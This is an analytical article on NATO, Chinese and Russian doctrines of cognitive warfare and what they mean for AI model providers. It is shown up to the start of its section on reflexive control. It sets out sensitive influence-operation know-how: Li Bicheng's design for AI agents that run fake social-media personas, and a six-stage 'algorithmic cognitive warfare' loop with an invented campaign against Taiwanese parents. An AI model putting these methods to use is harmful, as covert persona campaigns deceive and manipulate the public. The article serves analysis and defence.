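# Military doctrines of cognitive warfare and what they imply for AI model providers

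## What cognitive warfare means and what counts as doctrine

Cognitive warfare is what NATO and most Western writers call contests over how people and institutions perceive events and make decisions. A well-known example is Russia's response to the March 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter Yulia. The forensic evidence pointed to Moscow, and Russia answered with dozens of incompatible stories, including claims that the agent came from a British laboratory, that the British had staged the attack, and that the Skripals had poisoned themselves. In Small Wars Journal's *Sovereign Shield, Alliance Sword* (2026), Tanna Krewson, the architect of NATO's concept of cognitive warfare, and Peter Clarke, one of the main writers of its communications doctrine, argue that the stories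 could succeed without anyone believing any one of them, as long as people concluded that the truth was in dispute and probably out of reach.

Other militaries use different terms. Chinese officers write about cognitive domain operations. Russian officers write about information confrontation and reflexive control, which means giving opponents information that leads them to choose, by their own reasoning, what you want. Much of this work consists of writing, translating, sorting and adapting messages. AI models now do all of that cheaply, so what these military texts mean matters to the companies that train the models.

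### Neighbouring terms

Krewson and Clarke use one example to distinguish the terms. To break an enemy army's will to fight, a force bombards it heavily while dropping leaflets that tell the soldiers their commanders have deserted them. The leaflets are propaganda. Psychological operations (PSYOP), which the US military has also called military information support operations (MISO), are the capability used to write and deliver them. Information operations is the staff function that chooses the intended effect and coordinates everything used to achieve it, including the bombardment. If the force also broke into the army's computers to disable them, that would be a cyber operation. If it used the same break-in to send the soldiers text messages, Krewson and Clarke would assign the task to the information staff, because the target would then be a person.

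| Term | Target | Means | Intended effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | Any audience, in war or peace | Chosen facts, symbols and stories, true or false | Beliefs and behaviour that serve the sender |
| Psychological operations | Selected foreign audiences | Planned messages and supporting acts | Attitudes or behaviour that help a military or political objective |
| Information warfare | The flow of information and the systems that carry it | Jamming, intrusion, deception and messaging together | An opponent who knows less, or knows it too late |
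| Cyber operations | Computers, networks and data | Intrusion and malicious code | Machines that fail, leak or mislead |
| Cognitive warfare | How soldiers, leaders and civilians reason and decide | Anything from social media posts to air strikes | Worse decisions by the opponent, better ones on one's own side |

An act counts as cognitive warfare because of its purpose, whatever tool it uses. A commander who bombs a bridge to cut a supply route may also shake the local population's faith in its government, but only as a by-product. The same strike would be cognitive warfare if the commander chose the bridge because of what its loss would mean to that population.

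NATO officially defines cognitive warfare as “the fight for cognitive superiority”, conducted through coordinated military and non-military activity in peace, crisis and war. Krewson and Clarke read this strictly, taking cognitive warfare to be the contest itself, like naval warfare, and not something a state “does”. NATO's *Cognitive Warfare* (2025), a research report by the alliance's Chief Scientist, quotes the definition but then treats cognitive warfare as something that adversaries wage. Most other writers also use the term in this looser sense.

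François du Cluzel, a French officer whose studies for NATO did much to spread the term, argued that psychological operations try to change what people think, whereas cognitive warfare tries to change how they reason. Small Wars Journal's *Assessing “Cognitive Warfare”* (2025), a survey of the literature, casts doubt on whether this distinction is valid or useful. It is also hard to apply from outside. An investigator who finds a network of fake accounts can see which beliefs the messages promoted, but the messages alone seldom show whether their author hoped to damage readers' judgement in general. The definitions are also in tension, because the Chief Scientist's report allows for cognitive warfare with no specific audience, while the survey began from a definition based on “targeted and tailored messages”.

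The plainer term "influence operation" is more useful for describing actual cases. It means an organised effort to change an audience's beliefs or behaviour, and such an operation is covert when it hides its source.

### Where the idea comes from

The phrase "cognitive warfare" goes back to at least 1996, according to *Defining Cognitive Warfare*, a systematic literature review, though 94 per cent of the scholarly work on it has appeared since 2021. *中国人民解放軍が想定する認知域作戦の特徴* (Naganuma 長沼, 2025), a paper on Chinese cognitive domain operations from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, traces the thinking behind cognitive warfare to three US ideas that took shape from the 1990s onward. Command-and-control warfare targeted an enemy's ability to direct its forces rather than the forces themselves. Information operations followed, combining messaging, deception and electronic attack to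 disrupt an enemy's decisions and protect one's own. Network-centric warfare aimed to link sensors, commanders and weapons so closely that one side would understand the battle sooner than the other.

All three drew on the decision loop described by John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and theorist. In Boyd's account, a fighter observes the situation, orients (works out what the observations mean, using experience and expectation), decides, acts, and then observes the result. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare, Part 1* (Murray, Annett and Giordano, 2026) summarises Boyd's view that whoever goes through this observe-orient-decide-act loop faster and more skilfully has the advantage. A side can therefore win by speeding up its own loop or by disrupting its opponent's. The Salisbury stories fit the second method. They were aimed at orientation, making it harder to draw a conclusion from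 the forensic evidence without changing the evidence itself.

NATO writers refer to Boyd's OODA loop by name. Chinese writers seem to have drawn on it less directly, through the American idea of network-centric warfare. In August 2003 an article in *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of China's People's Liberation Army (PLA), discussed that idea and divided cognitive superiority into perception, knowledge, psychology and decision-making. Naganuma finds that Chinese authors still use this division and also claim, much as Boyd did, that deciding faster leaves the enemy less room to think.

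Since then, an idea about confusing commanders has grown into one about whole populations. A 2005 Pentagon document on network-centric warfare distinguished two domains. The cognitive domain was the mind of the fighter, including morale, training and grasp of the situation, while the social domain covered culture, values and beliefs. Naganuma points out that today's "cognitive domain" includes much of what then counted as social.

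### Old practice, new name?

Given this history, some officers ask whether the term describes anything new. Cole Livieratos, a US Army officer who wrote the Army's information advantage concept, argues in Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Is Cognitive Warfare Dead on Arrival?* that psychological operations (PSYOP) have always targeted the enemy's decisions. In his view, PSYOP in a conventional war looks almost exactly like what people now call cognitive warfare, and cognitive warfare in an insurgency looks like the influence campaigns that followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. ComplexDiscovery's *Invisible by Design* reports that two German researchers, Christoph Deppe and Gary Schaal, make a similar argument in more academic terms, criticizing NATO's concept for “conceptual stretching”.

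Livieratos is more concerned with the problems the new label hides, above all measurement, than with whether the concept is new. To show that it slowed an enemy commander's decisions, a force would need to know how fast the commander would have decided otherwise, and to separate the effect of its own messages from fatigue, bad staff work and everything else that happens in a war. Livieratos thinks this is impossible in practice. Programmes that cannot show results are also easy to cut. Between 2009 and 2015, Congress reduced the US military's information operations budget by 74 per cent, far out of proportion to changes in other operational spending. Congress has since ordered the Pentagon to define cognitive warfare and explain how it relates to the older activities.

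There are two replies to the sceptics, one about the idea and one about the tools. James Giordano, who worked on NATO's first studies of the subject from 2018, insists in Giordano (2026), *Cognitive Warfare 2026*, that it is more than “PSYOPS with better tools”. Marsili (2025), in *Cognitive Warfare in Historical Perspective*, accepts most of the history the sceptics cite, from wartime leaflets to the Cold War broadcasts of Radio Free Europe, but argues that data and AI have changed the practice in scale, speed and personalisation. An operator with data on individuals and AI that generates text can send each person something different every day, whereas a radio station sent one programme to everyone within range.

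The second reply is stronger because anyone can check that tailored messages have become much cheaper to produce. But this does not show that they change more minds than leaflets did, and even the advocates make only modest claims about that. Krewson and Clarke call the evidence for all kinds of influence operations thin, and base their own case on making an adversary's work harder and more expensive.

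### Models, providers and access

If the tools are what is new, it matters who controls them. An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and software that uses them to turn a written instruction, or prompt, into text, images or code. A model provider is a company that trains a model and offers it to others, which it can do in two ways.

With a hosted model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, the weights stay on computers that the provider controls, and every prompt goes there. The provider can screen prompts and answers, refuse requests, and connect them to an account's email address, payment details and network address. How much of this data it keeps depends on its privacy terms, and some business customers pay to have it store almost nothing. The provider does not see whether a customer posted the text, under what name, or whether anyone read it. To learn that, its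 investigators have to match the text against what they or others find on social media.

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it on their own machines. The company that trained the model doesn't receive their prompts, so it can't screen them or close an account. A licence may forbid deception, but a state agency running the model in its own building has little reason to worry about a licence, and a competent user can retrain the model until it stops refusing. When a third company hosts an open-weight model for customers, that company, rather than the original developer, can see how they use it.

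Banning an account ends one customer's access to one hosted service. It leaves fake social media profiles in place, along with everything the model has already written. The operator can register again under another name, buy access through a reseller, or switch to a rival service or an open-weight model. A ban delays the operator and adds expense, but the provider gets no further evidence from the closed account. Providers describe some of these bans in published threat reports, which cannot cover models running on someone else's hardware.

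### The Breakout Scale

A provider that finds an operation also has to say how much it mattered. Many investigators judge this with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, then director of investigations at the network-analysis firm Graphika, published through the Brookings Institution in 2020. The paper presents the scale as a way to compare operations as they come to light, using only evidence that others can observe and check.

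A forged memo announcing that a port will close is in Category One if it circulates in one community on one platform, such as a group of dockworkers on Facebook. It is in Category Two if it reaches that community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform. In Category Three, it has spread to several communities and several platforms but is still confined to social media. It enters Category Four when mainstream news outlets repeat it, and Category Five when a celebrity or political candidate does. It enters Category Six when it leads to a policy response or some other concrete action. An operation that calls for violence is also in Category Six, even if its audience is small.

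Nimmo designed the Breakout Scale so that analysts would not have to measure changes in anyone's behaviour, according to Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale*. This makes the scale usable but limits what a score can mean. A Category Four operation has reached journalists, but they may have repeated the story to debunk it. An operation that patiently befriends two hundred people in a closed forum may never leave Category One, however much it changes their opinions. Anthropic ran into this limit in April 2025, after uncovering a commercial service that used its model Claude to run fake personas for paying clients. The company called for further measures centred on relationship-building and community integration, and *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* takes up that call.

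### What counts as doctrine

A field manual is better evidence of what a military will do than a general's speech or a newspaper essay, though writing about this subject often treats all three as equal. A Canadian Forces manual defines doctrine in the usual way, as the “fundamental principles by which the military forces guide their actions”, which are authoritative but require judgement. *The JWC Doctrine Development Process*, from NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, notes that alliance doctrine also needs the consensus of NATO's member states. A concept ranks below doctrine. The Modern War Institute at West Point describes it as a vision of a future force that should differ clearly from current doctrine, so a concept is fairly good evidence that the force does not work that way yet.

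| Source | Who stands behind it | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Binding doctrine | The force or alliance that adopted it | How commanders should plan and fight now |
| Approved concept | A senior command | The changes that command wants |
| Staff-college textbook | An academy, sometimes an editorial committee | What officers learn |
| Journal article | Its authors | The state of professional debate |
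| Newspaper commentary | Its authors and an editor | Arguments the institution will print |
| Procurement document | A unit with money to spend | What the unit wants to buy |

Procurement documents rank lowest because they have no authority over how anyone fights, but a tender with a budget is better evidence of intent than essays are. It doesn't show that the product was delivered or that it worked.

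In April 2023 *PLA Daily* published an essay whose title called generative AI a new weapon for cognitive confrontation. This shows that two authors held that view and that the editors were willing to print it. *Observations on PLA Studies* (Mattis, 2015) explains why it is risky to infer more. Militaries need to debate tactics in print, and most of what Chinese officers publish on the subject is opinion, not a statement of what the PLA intends. The texts often fail to distinguish what the force has from what it would like to have, and some are meant to deter foreigners or rouse readers at home. Mattis cites a rule of thumb from the research organisation CNA that authoritative books tend to have a principal editor and an editorial committee instead of individual authors, and to have gone through the relevant PLA departments. RAND (2023) drew on Chinese military books, journals, media reports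 and patent filings for a study of psychological warfare and judged none of them “singularly authoritative”. The newspaper essays also use terms inconsistently. Naganuma found that Chinese military authors use the word for “domain” (域) to mean a region, a field of activity or a layer of war, and that there is no official standard for its meaning.

Western texts need the same care. In 2020 du Cluzel, writing for an innovation hub under NATO's Allied Command Transformation, proposed that the alliance recognise a sixth, "human" domain of operations alongside land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. NATO has not done so, as the Chief Scientist's 2025 report notes, and that report itself carries a disclaimer that it is not NATO's official position. Scholars still mistake such studies for policy. *Defining Cognitive Warfare* dates the formal adoption of cognitive warfare into NATO doctrine to 2020,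 when the hub had only begun to explore the idea. The command's *Allied Command Transformation develops the Cognitive Warfare Concept to Combat Disinformation* (2024) described the concept as still under development.

NATO has since approved it, but approval does not amount to a capability. The alliance's planners have set requirements for strategic communications, the function that oversees its messaging, but according to Krewson and Clarke, member states have not committed enough to meet most of them.

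## Chinese military writing on cognitive domain operations

Chinese officers have discussed cognitive domain operations (认知域作战) in print for more than a decade, but the idea is not yet doctrine. The PLA's official dictionary of military terms does not define it, because the latest edition came out in 2011, before the term was widely used. The 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from the PLA's National Defense University, lists space, the deep sea and biology among the new domains of war but does not include cognition. Even so, *Exploring the Implications of Generative AI for Chinese Military Cyber-Enabled Influence Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2024), a RAND analyst's testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, identifies cognitive domain operations as the PLA's main concept for online influence operations.

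China's leaders have said little in public about cognitive domain operations. Naganuma notes that the 2019 defence white paper discusses AI-driven warfare but not the cognitive domain. In October 2022 Xi Jinping called for a larger share of forces able to fight in new domains, but a later *PLA Daily* article, not Xi, counted the cognitive domain among them.

### From the three warfares to the cognitive domain

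The PLA's older framework, from the mid-2000s, is the "three warfares" of public opinion, psychological and legal warfare. If China blockaded Taiwan, public opinion warfare might mean telling foreign audiences that Taipei had provoked it. Psychological warfare might mean telling Taiwanese conscripts that no American help was coming, and legal warfare might mean arguing that the blockade was a police matter in Chinese waters.

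Cognitive domain operations grew mainly out of psychological warfare. *Cognitive Domain Operations* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2019) traces three phases of PLA research. Around 2005, PLA writers studied how commanders make decisions in wartime, and did not see the internet as the main way to reach them. Between 2013 and 2016, they worried about China's vulnerability. Protesters in Iran in 2009 and then in the Arab Spring had used American social media, and PLA writers concluded that Washington could turn the same platforms against the Communist Party. From 2016, they began to discuss using social media this way against foreign populations, in peacetime as well as in war.

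The newer concept updates the three warfares for an age of AI and is broader. PLA authors divide it into “reading the brain”, “controlling the brain”, “resembling the brain” (building computers modelled on it) and “strengthening the brain” (improving their own soldiers' performance). Some of this work involves biology and hardware. A PLA university has helped develop a brain-computer interface that trains special forces in visual perception, although one *PLA Daily* author doubted in 2021 that such technology would be ready soon. Language models are relevant mostly to “reading” and “controlling” the brain.

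PLA authors usually present cognitive domain operations as a response to American practice. The 2015 edition of *Science of Military Strategy* accused "some countries" of using Twitter and Facebook to start revolutions. In *俄乌冲突中的认知域对抗*, a 2024 study of the war in Ukraine from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, Chu Zhaofeng and Zhu Pengjin argue that the West used its control of platforms and media to undermine Russian support for the war. They also argue that China must improve both attack and defence to cope with similar American plans.

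This is partly true, since the vocabulary is American and the Pentagon has run covert accounts. But PLA writers also copy each other's mistakes. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found an article that wrongly described a 2016 US Army manual as focused on the cognitive domain, apparently because its writers had relied on other PLA texts. The framing is also useful to them because, according to the US Defense Department, Beijing regards influence operations as defensive if they counter what it sees as foreign subversion. A 2022 article in the journal *Military Correspondent* cited Western “smears” as its reason for urging China to flood enemy social networks with bots. A Chinese text about an American threat may therefore also describe what its author wants China to do.

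### Zeng's four tactics

Zeng Huafeng, of the National University of Defense Technology, is the best known of these theorists. With Shi Haiming, Zeng wrote a 2014 book on “mind superiority” (制脑权), a term modelled on superiority at sea or in the air. In a *PLA Daily* interview that June, Zeng named four tactics for achieving it, which Beauchamp-Mustafaga summarises:

- **Perception manipulation** uses propaganda narratives to change how people see events.
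- **Cutting off historical memory** makes people open to new values.
- **Changing the paradigm of thinking** targets elites in order to change their ideology.
- **Deconstructing symbols** challenges a nation's identity.

In a 2017 article, Zeng and Zhu Xueling defined the space in which this happens as the one where “feelings, perception, understanding, beliefs, and values exist” and where people make decisions by reasoning. This list is almost the same as the one in the Pentagon's 2005 description of the cognitive domain. Zeng and Zhu took American psychological operations against the Soviet Union as their model for using information and popular culture as weapons.

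An operator with fake accounts can attempt perception manipulation in a week. The other three tactics would take years and probably require some control over a country's schools, publishers or universities. They describe how Zeng thinks a rival could bring down a political system, but give little guidance to a unit that has to write posts.

### Wartime and peacetime aims

The 2022 newspaper essays are more specific. Liu Shuguang, writing in *PLA Daily* that October, described cognitive domain operations as a contest of consciousness and thought, waged in peace and war by selecting, processing and passing on information to influence judgement and win people over. In September, Zhang Guangsheng and two co-authors had set out what they called the basic essentials of cognitive domain operations in the same newspaper. Naganuma cites their essay among the essays that list brain science and neuroscience,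 along with AI, as important technologies.

In war, these writers want enemy commanders to make bad decisions and enemy troops to lose their morale and, for a time, their ability to fight. *中国が推進する認知戦の姿*, a presentation by Iida 飯田, another researcher at Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes two of the methods. "Cognitive suppression" hides one's own movements, for example by using large numbers of drones to defeat enemy reconnaissance. "Cognitive shaping" feeds the enemy false information. In 2011, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology proposed doing this by imitating the voices of national leaders and battlefield commanders. In a war over Taiwan, the PLA would also want to weaken the population's will to resist and persuade the United States to stay out.

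The peacetime aims in the essays concern whole societies and include destroying trust in a government, dividing public opinion, undermining a society's values and even overthrowing the state. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026) treats cognitive warfare as central to a campaign of diplomatic, economic and military pressure in which small steps add up over years. In Naganuma's reading of the essays, the goal is to make an opponent give in with little or no fighting.

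The emphasis can change in a crisis, as it did when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Taiwan's defence ministry counted the false or disputed items it attributed to China between 1 August and midday on 8 August, and grouped them by whether they appeared before or after China's military exercises began on 4 August.

| Apparent purpose | Before the exercises | During the exercises |
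|---|---|---|
| Suggest that China is about to take Taiwan by force | 13 | 78 |
| Damage the government's standing | 12 | 39 |
| Disturb military and civilian morale | 6 | 124 |

Attacks on morale rose from about a fifth of the items to about half. Naganuma concludes that the PLA had moved from theory to practice. The count only partly supports this, because it comes from one of the parties and most of the items came from anonymous accounts that could belong to many different Chinese organizations.

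The PLA's Eastern Theater Command itself published one item, a photograph of a Chinese sailor watching a Taiwanese frigate through binoculars, seemingly from close by. The Taiwan FactCheck Center found signs that the photograph had been altered.

### Intelligentized and algorithmic cognitive warfare

PLA theorists describe modern war as passing through three stages. In mechanised war, machines supply the force. Informatised war adds networks, as in the similar American idea of network-centric warfare. In “intelligentized” war (智能化), AI also interprets the data and helps decide what to do.

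"Algorithmic cognitive warfare" (算法认知战) applies this approach to persuasion. *The evolution and development trends of cognitive domain operations* (Chen Changxiao et al., 2024), a paper from the PLA Air Force Early Warning Academy, presents it as the latest of three styles. Psychological warfare relied on stratagems, public opinion warfare relied on mass media, and the new style relies on algorithms that decide what each person sees.

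In a 2023 article, Chen and co-authors divided such an operation into six stages, which the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Decoding China’s AI-Powered ‘Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare’* (2024) explains in English. The right-hand column below illustrates each stage with an invented campaign to turn Taiwanese parents against longer military service.

| Stage | What the algorithms should do | Invented example |
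|---|---|---|
| User portrait | Collect data, infer people's state of mind, map who is linked to whom | Find parents who already complain about the army |
| Attracting attention | Generate content that suits a person's mood at that moment | Post about bad barracks food in the week call-up letters arrive |
| Suggesting reference | Make the issue seem to spread naturally, so that people think they judged for themselves | The complaint appears to trend on its own |
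| Inducing reaction | Use platforms' recommendation systems to regroup people with others who agree | Parents see mostly each other's posts |
| Timely intervention | Send messages that keep the new groups moving the right way | Supply a fresh grievance when interest fades |
| Supervising gratification | Watch how members reward and police one another, and test messages on the group | Learn which complaints members repeat |

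Operators can use what they learn in the last stage to improve the next set of portraits, so the process works as a loop of collecting data, profiling, generating, delivering, measuring and adjusting.

Regrouping people is the weakest part because it depends on recommendation systems that belong to someone else. An outsider can try to game Facebook's algorithm but cannot set it. The authors also have little evidence that any of this changes minds. A Chinese scholar in the same debate cites Cambridge Analytica, the firm that harvested millions of Facebook profiles for political campaigns, as proof of what algorithms can do, but collecting profiles doesn't show that anyone voted differently.

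The other example is the war in Ukraine. Fang Xingdong and a co-author argued in 2022 that Ukraine's use of social media to show how it differed from Russia had worked better than Moscow's grand story about history. They advised moving away from “ideology and propaganda”, which would be a big change for the Communist Party.

The loop also needs a great deal of intelligence. In a 2024 *Military Digest* article on using AI to analyse open sources for algorithmic cognitive warfare, Li Lingzhi, Li Hao and Feng Xun call algorithms the core of the method but intelligence the key to it. They want software that finds hidden connections between people and events in large datasets. Researchers in this field mention shopping histories and travel habits as useful inputs. The Special Competitive Studies Project points out that much of this data is not public, so China would have to buy or steal it. It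 adds that large thefts attributed to the Chinese government, from the US Office of Personnel Management, Marriott and Equifax, would fit the need. Those thefts took place years before the articles appeared, so they show that China may have such data, but not that it took the data for this purpose.

### Li Bicheng's automated system

Among Chinese military writers on cognitive domain operations, Li Bicheng has come closest to designing the systems for carrying them out. Li worked for many years at PLA research institutions, including one that RAND's *The United States Isn't Ready for the New Age of AI-Fueled Disinformation* (2023) calls the PLA's top institute for information warfare. Li is now a professor at Huaqiao University in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan, and still publishes with PLA co-authors and receives PLA funding.

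In 2016 Li called for better “online information deception” and “online public opinion guidance”. A 2019 article, written with a researcher from Base 311, the PLA's influence unit, explained what was wrong with existing fake accounts. Their posts were mechanical and took no account of personality, occupation or age, so platforms easily spotted and deleted them. The proposed remedy was a set of “intelligent agents”, programs that would each run an online persona. Marcellino, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise of Generative AI and the Coming Era of Social Media*, translate the design, which works as follows:

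1. A command centre sends the system a report on the current state of online opinion, along with orders on how to guide it.
2. The system picks a text-generation model to suit the topic, style and emotional tone in the orders, and writes posts that fit a particular character.
3. It adjusts its timing and methods to what people are saying online at that moment.
4. It publishes the posts according to each persona's habits.
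5. It coordinates the agents, so that many personas push in the same direction.

A 2020 diagram adds a training stage before the second step. In this stage, the system builds and stores the models it will later choose from. People set the aims, and software does most of the remaining work.

In 2019 the second step was missing because no available model could write convincingly in character. Language models now can, and Marcellino and colleagues think they could also help with timing, publication and coordination. Li continued in this direction with a January 2023 article on putting emotion into generated text, which used a version of BERT, an older Google language model. However, the system's only feedback is what people post, so it cannot measure whether the personas changed anyone's opinion or only added more posts.

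*Dr. Li Bicheng*, a later 183-page RAND report on Li by Smith, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues, uses Chinese-language sources to examine how the PLA has thought about online influence and tried to practise it. RAND's 2023 commentary had already described Li as “the ultimate insider” and Li's articles as an early sign of AI-assisted operations. Li's career and the co-author from Base 311 make it likely that the relevant people in the PLA read the design, but nobody has shown that the PLA built it.

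### What PLA authors expect of generative AI

PLA writers began discussing ChatGPT in March 2023, about four months after its release. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found that they mostly applied it to existing tactics. That April, authors including a leading researcher at a state institute that supplies command systems to the PLA argued that ChatGPT-based bots could have personalities and political positions, reply to other users and keep up long conversations. In June, Chen Changxiao and co-authors described "precision cognitive attacks", in which a model analyses a person's preferences and then writes text tailored to that person. They also thought generative AI would make it cheaper and less conspicuous to divide a society into small, closed groups. Earlier campaigns had to use topics that were already trending, which made them easy to identify.

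AI appeals to the PLA partly because, as its researchers often complain, it lacks people who know foreign languages and cultures well. Even writing for Taiwanese readers is difficult, because mainland Mandarin differs from what Taiwanese people write. A 2017 article by a graduate student at a PLA political academy explained how to change sentence patterns and vocabulary for PTT, a popular Taiwanese forum, because unaltered posts were “very easy to spot”. According to Naganuma, Chinese messages were still recognizable by their wording during the Pelosi visit.

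These texts also contain doubts about generative AI. Hu Xiaofeng, a prominent PLA researcher, wrote in *PLA Daily* that people should neither underestimate nor overestimate it, and named training data, trust and transparency as problems. Others noted that the models invented facts and missed puns and historical allusions. The April 2023 article put Chinese companies two to three years behind ChatGPT, and military suppliers further behind. The gap has since shrunk to months for the best Chinese models.

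Many authors were more worried about American models than excited by Chinese ones. The April 2023 essay that called generative AI a new weapon for cognitive confrontation also warned that ChatGPT would quietly pass on Western values to Chinese users. Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA text that proposed building pro-Party bias into an open-weight model for foreigners. But Chinese rules already require public models to avoid politically unacceptable answers, so a model exported for commercial reasons may favour the Party's version of events anyway.

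### Who would carry out the operations

Base 311, also known as Unit 61716, is the only PLA unit known to specialise in influence operations, and it has long focused on Taiwan. It belonged to the Strategic Support Force, which the PLA split in April 2024 into separate forces for information support, space and cyberspace. It is unclear which force the unit belongs to now, though the Special Competitive Studies Project suggests that it may have moved to the Information Support Force.

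Two of its staff wrote a 2018 article that Marcellino and colleagues take to be a guide to manipulating Facebook. It advised joining existing communities, chatting about harmless subjects, and adding political messages only when the time was right. In an October 2018 article, engineers from the unit called for better language processing and sentiment analysis, and for buying or renting equipment from civilian companies. They admitted that the PLA had done “little research” on the equipment needed for mainstream social networks. If this was accurate, the unit was still improvising. Taiwan blamed the Strategic Support Force for interfering in its November 2018 elections, but published no specific evidence.

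Other parts of the PLA have their own targets. The Jamestown Foundation's *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions* describes a 2022 master's thesis from a Strategic Support Force university that translated part of a Vietnamese book on military culture. The stated purpose was to help China conduct cognitive domain operations against Vietnam.

The PLA would be one of many participants in cognitive domain operations. The Party's propaganda and united front departments, the foreign ministry, the internet regulator and the ministries of state security and public security probably all take part in online influence. In October 2023 the state broadcaster's Party committee told its staff to get better at winning “cognitive warfare”, which Naganuma calls a rare public use of the term by a Party or government body. One *PLA Daily* essay also calls for enlisting journalists,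 actors, doctors, teachers and influencers. Language-model use by police “cyber special operations” and contractors such as GoLaxy is better documented than use by the PLA.

### Writing and capability

Analysts disagree about how much of this the PLA can do. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article published by the US Marine Corps University, gives the most alarming assessment. It calls Chinese cognitive warfare an existential threat to Taiwan and to democracies worldwide, and treats weapons that act on the nervous system as part of it. Brendan Mulvaney, who directs the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, makes a narrower claim in a study reported by The Washington Times (2025). He says the PLA is already trying to shape opinion before any war, and counts military activity around Taiwan as part of that effort.

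PLA purchasing gives some support to those who think the PLA's capability is growing. *China's Military AI Wish List*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found PLA requests for technology to generate and detect deepfakes. It suggests that the PLA published such detailed requests to attract commercial suppliers. The requests are good evidence of intent, though some of the equipment would also help a unit recognise forgeries.

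The evidence of a gap between ambition and practice is stronger for the most ambitious goals. Takagi (2026), in *How China Views the Cognitive Element of a War for Taiwan*, studied military theory essays in *PLA Daily* from 2023 and 2024. The essays discussed AI constantly, but mostly for practical jobs such as understanding the battlefield, supporting decisions and running unmanned weapons. Their discussion of cognitive domain operations was mainly about persuading large populations. Takagi concludes that intimidating leaders or manipulating their decisions directly remains “largely theoretical”.

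In testimony in early 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga reported no direct evidence that the PLA was using generative AI for influence operations, though other Chinese actors had begun to. The testimony gives three possible reasons: open sources don't reveal it, the PLA adopts technology slowly, or the PLA decided against it. It also argues that the PLA could start at any time, since even the original ChatGPT would have been good enough for its basic needs.

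 Producing text is no longer the obstacle for the PLA, while data, access to platforms and knowledge of the audience still are.

Marcellino and colleagues point out that China's internet censorship makes it harder for its own officers to learn how Americans talk and argue. Covert Chinese campaigns abroad have tended to repeat lines that the Party approves at home, even when these persuade few foreigners. A language model creates a new risk for the officer in charge, because it may write something the Party forbids. Chinese researchers noticed this when they asked ChatGPT where COVID-19 came from and it answered “China”. The PLA could train a politically reliable model instead, but Beauchamp-Mustafaga expects that this would make the model less effective. Officials may also keep funding ineffective campaigns because they think Xi wants them.

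The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing's War Strategy* (2025) extends the criticism to war planning. The PLA last fought a major conflict in 1979, against Vietnam, and uses AI-supported wargames to make up for its lack of recent combat experience. This is especially risky for cognitive operations. If planners assume that Taiwanese morale will collapse quickly, a simulation built on that assumption will tend to confirm it, and a junior officer has little reason to object.

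The political limits may be loosening in practice. Before Taiwan's 2024 elections, researchers there saw Chinese efforts shift from official outlets with openly ideological messages to unattributed accounts that amplified local complaints about corruption and the cost of living. An operator can write about such complaints without addressing any subject on which the Party has an official position.

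## Russian writing on information confrontation and reflexive control

Chinese military authors write mainly about persuading large populations. Reflexive control, the best-known Russian theory of influence, began with the narrower problem of how one commander can get another to make a particular mistake. Russian officials use the term information confrontation (informatsionnoye protivoborstvo) for struggle through information, which includes both kinds of influence as well as jamming, hacking and the defence of one's own networks.

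### The two halves of information confrontation

Information confrontation has a technical side, aimed at computers, networks and sensors, and a psychological side, aimed at people. Jelmar de Kievit, a Dutch marine officer writing in the journal *Militaire Spectator*, describes two cyberattacks on Ukraine that show the difference. In the opening minutes of the February 2022 invasion, hackers attacked a ground station of the Viasat satellite network, which the Ukrainian army used to communicate. Six weeks earlier, hackers had used technical means for a psychological purpose when they defaced Ukrainian government websites with a warning to be afraid and expect the worst.

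The division goes back at least to Russia's Military Doctrine of 2000. According to *No Water's Edge* (Wilde and Sherman, Carnegie Endowment, 2023), the doctrine listed hostile "information-technical, information-psychological" operations among the main external threats to the country. Vladimir Putin approved an Information Security Doctrine the same year. Western engineers use "information security" to mean keeping data confidential, accurate and available. Russian officials also use it to mean the state's control over public opinion, so an unwelcome news report can count as a breach.

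The fullest Russian military statement on information war is the Russian Government's *Conceptual Views Regarding the Activities of the Armed Forces* in the information space. Giles (2012), in *Russia’s Public Stance on Cyber Information Warfare*, dates its release to 22 December 2011 and calls it a “proto-doctrine”. *Conceptual Views* defines information war to include damaging critical systems, “massive brainwashing of the population” to destabilise a society, and forcing a state to make decisions that suit its opponent. Commanders are to plan intelligence, deception, electronic warfare and network defence as one system. Krewson and Clarke, by contrast, would assign hacking machines and messaging soldiers to different staffs.

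Most of the 2011 text concerns restraint. Using the forces abroad requires a presidential decision, and the rules favour negotiation and forbid "treacherous methods". The text describes influence mainly as a way to calm a conflict by explaining its causes to the world, to make it harder for whoever started it to escalate.

Later texts put more weight on building forces. According to the Cyber Policy Portal, a United Nations database, the defence section of the 2016 Information Security Doctrine calls for better “forces and means of information confrontation” and for countering psychological actions that undermine Russia's patriotic traditions. Vavríková (2026), in *Shaping Strategic Decision-Making Without Force*, also finds a call to develop such forces in the 2021 National Security Strategy. The wording is defensive, but Vavríková points out that it does not rule out action against other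 countries.

These official documents carry authority, but none of them explains how to run an influence operation, so analysts turn to officers' articles for that.

### How reflexive control works

Vladimir Lefebvre, a Soviet mathematician and psychologist, developed reflexive control in the 1960s while working on computer models of military decisions. In *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, Thomas (2004) reports that Lefebvre defined it as one enemy passing the other the reasons for making a decision. For example, an attacker needs to understand how the defender sees the situation and makes choices based on that view. The attacker then works backwards from the choice it wants the defender to make to the beliefs that would produce it, and supplies evidence for those beliefs.

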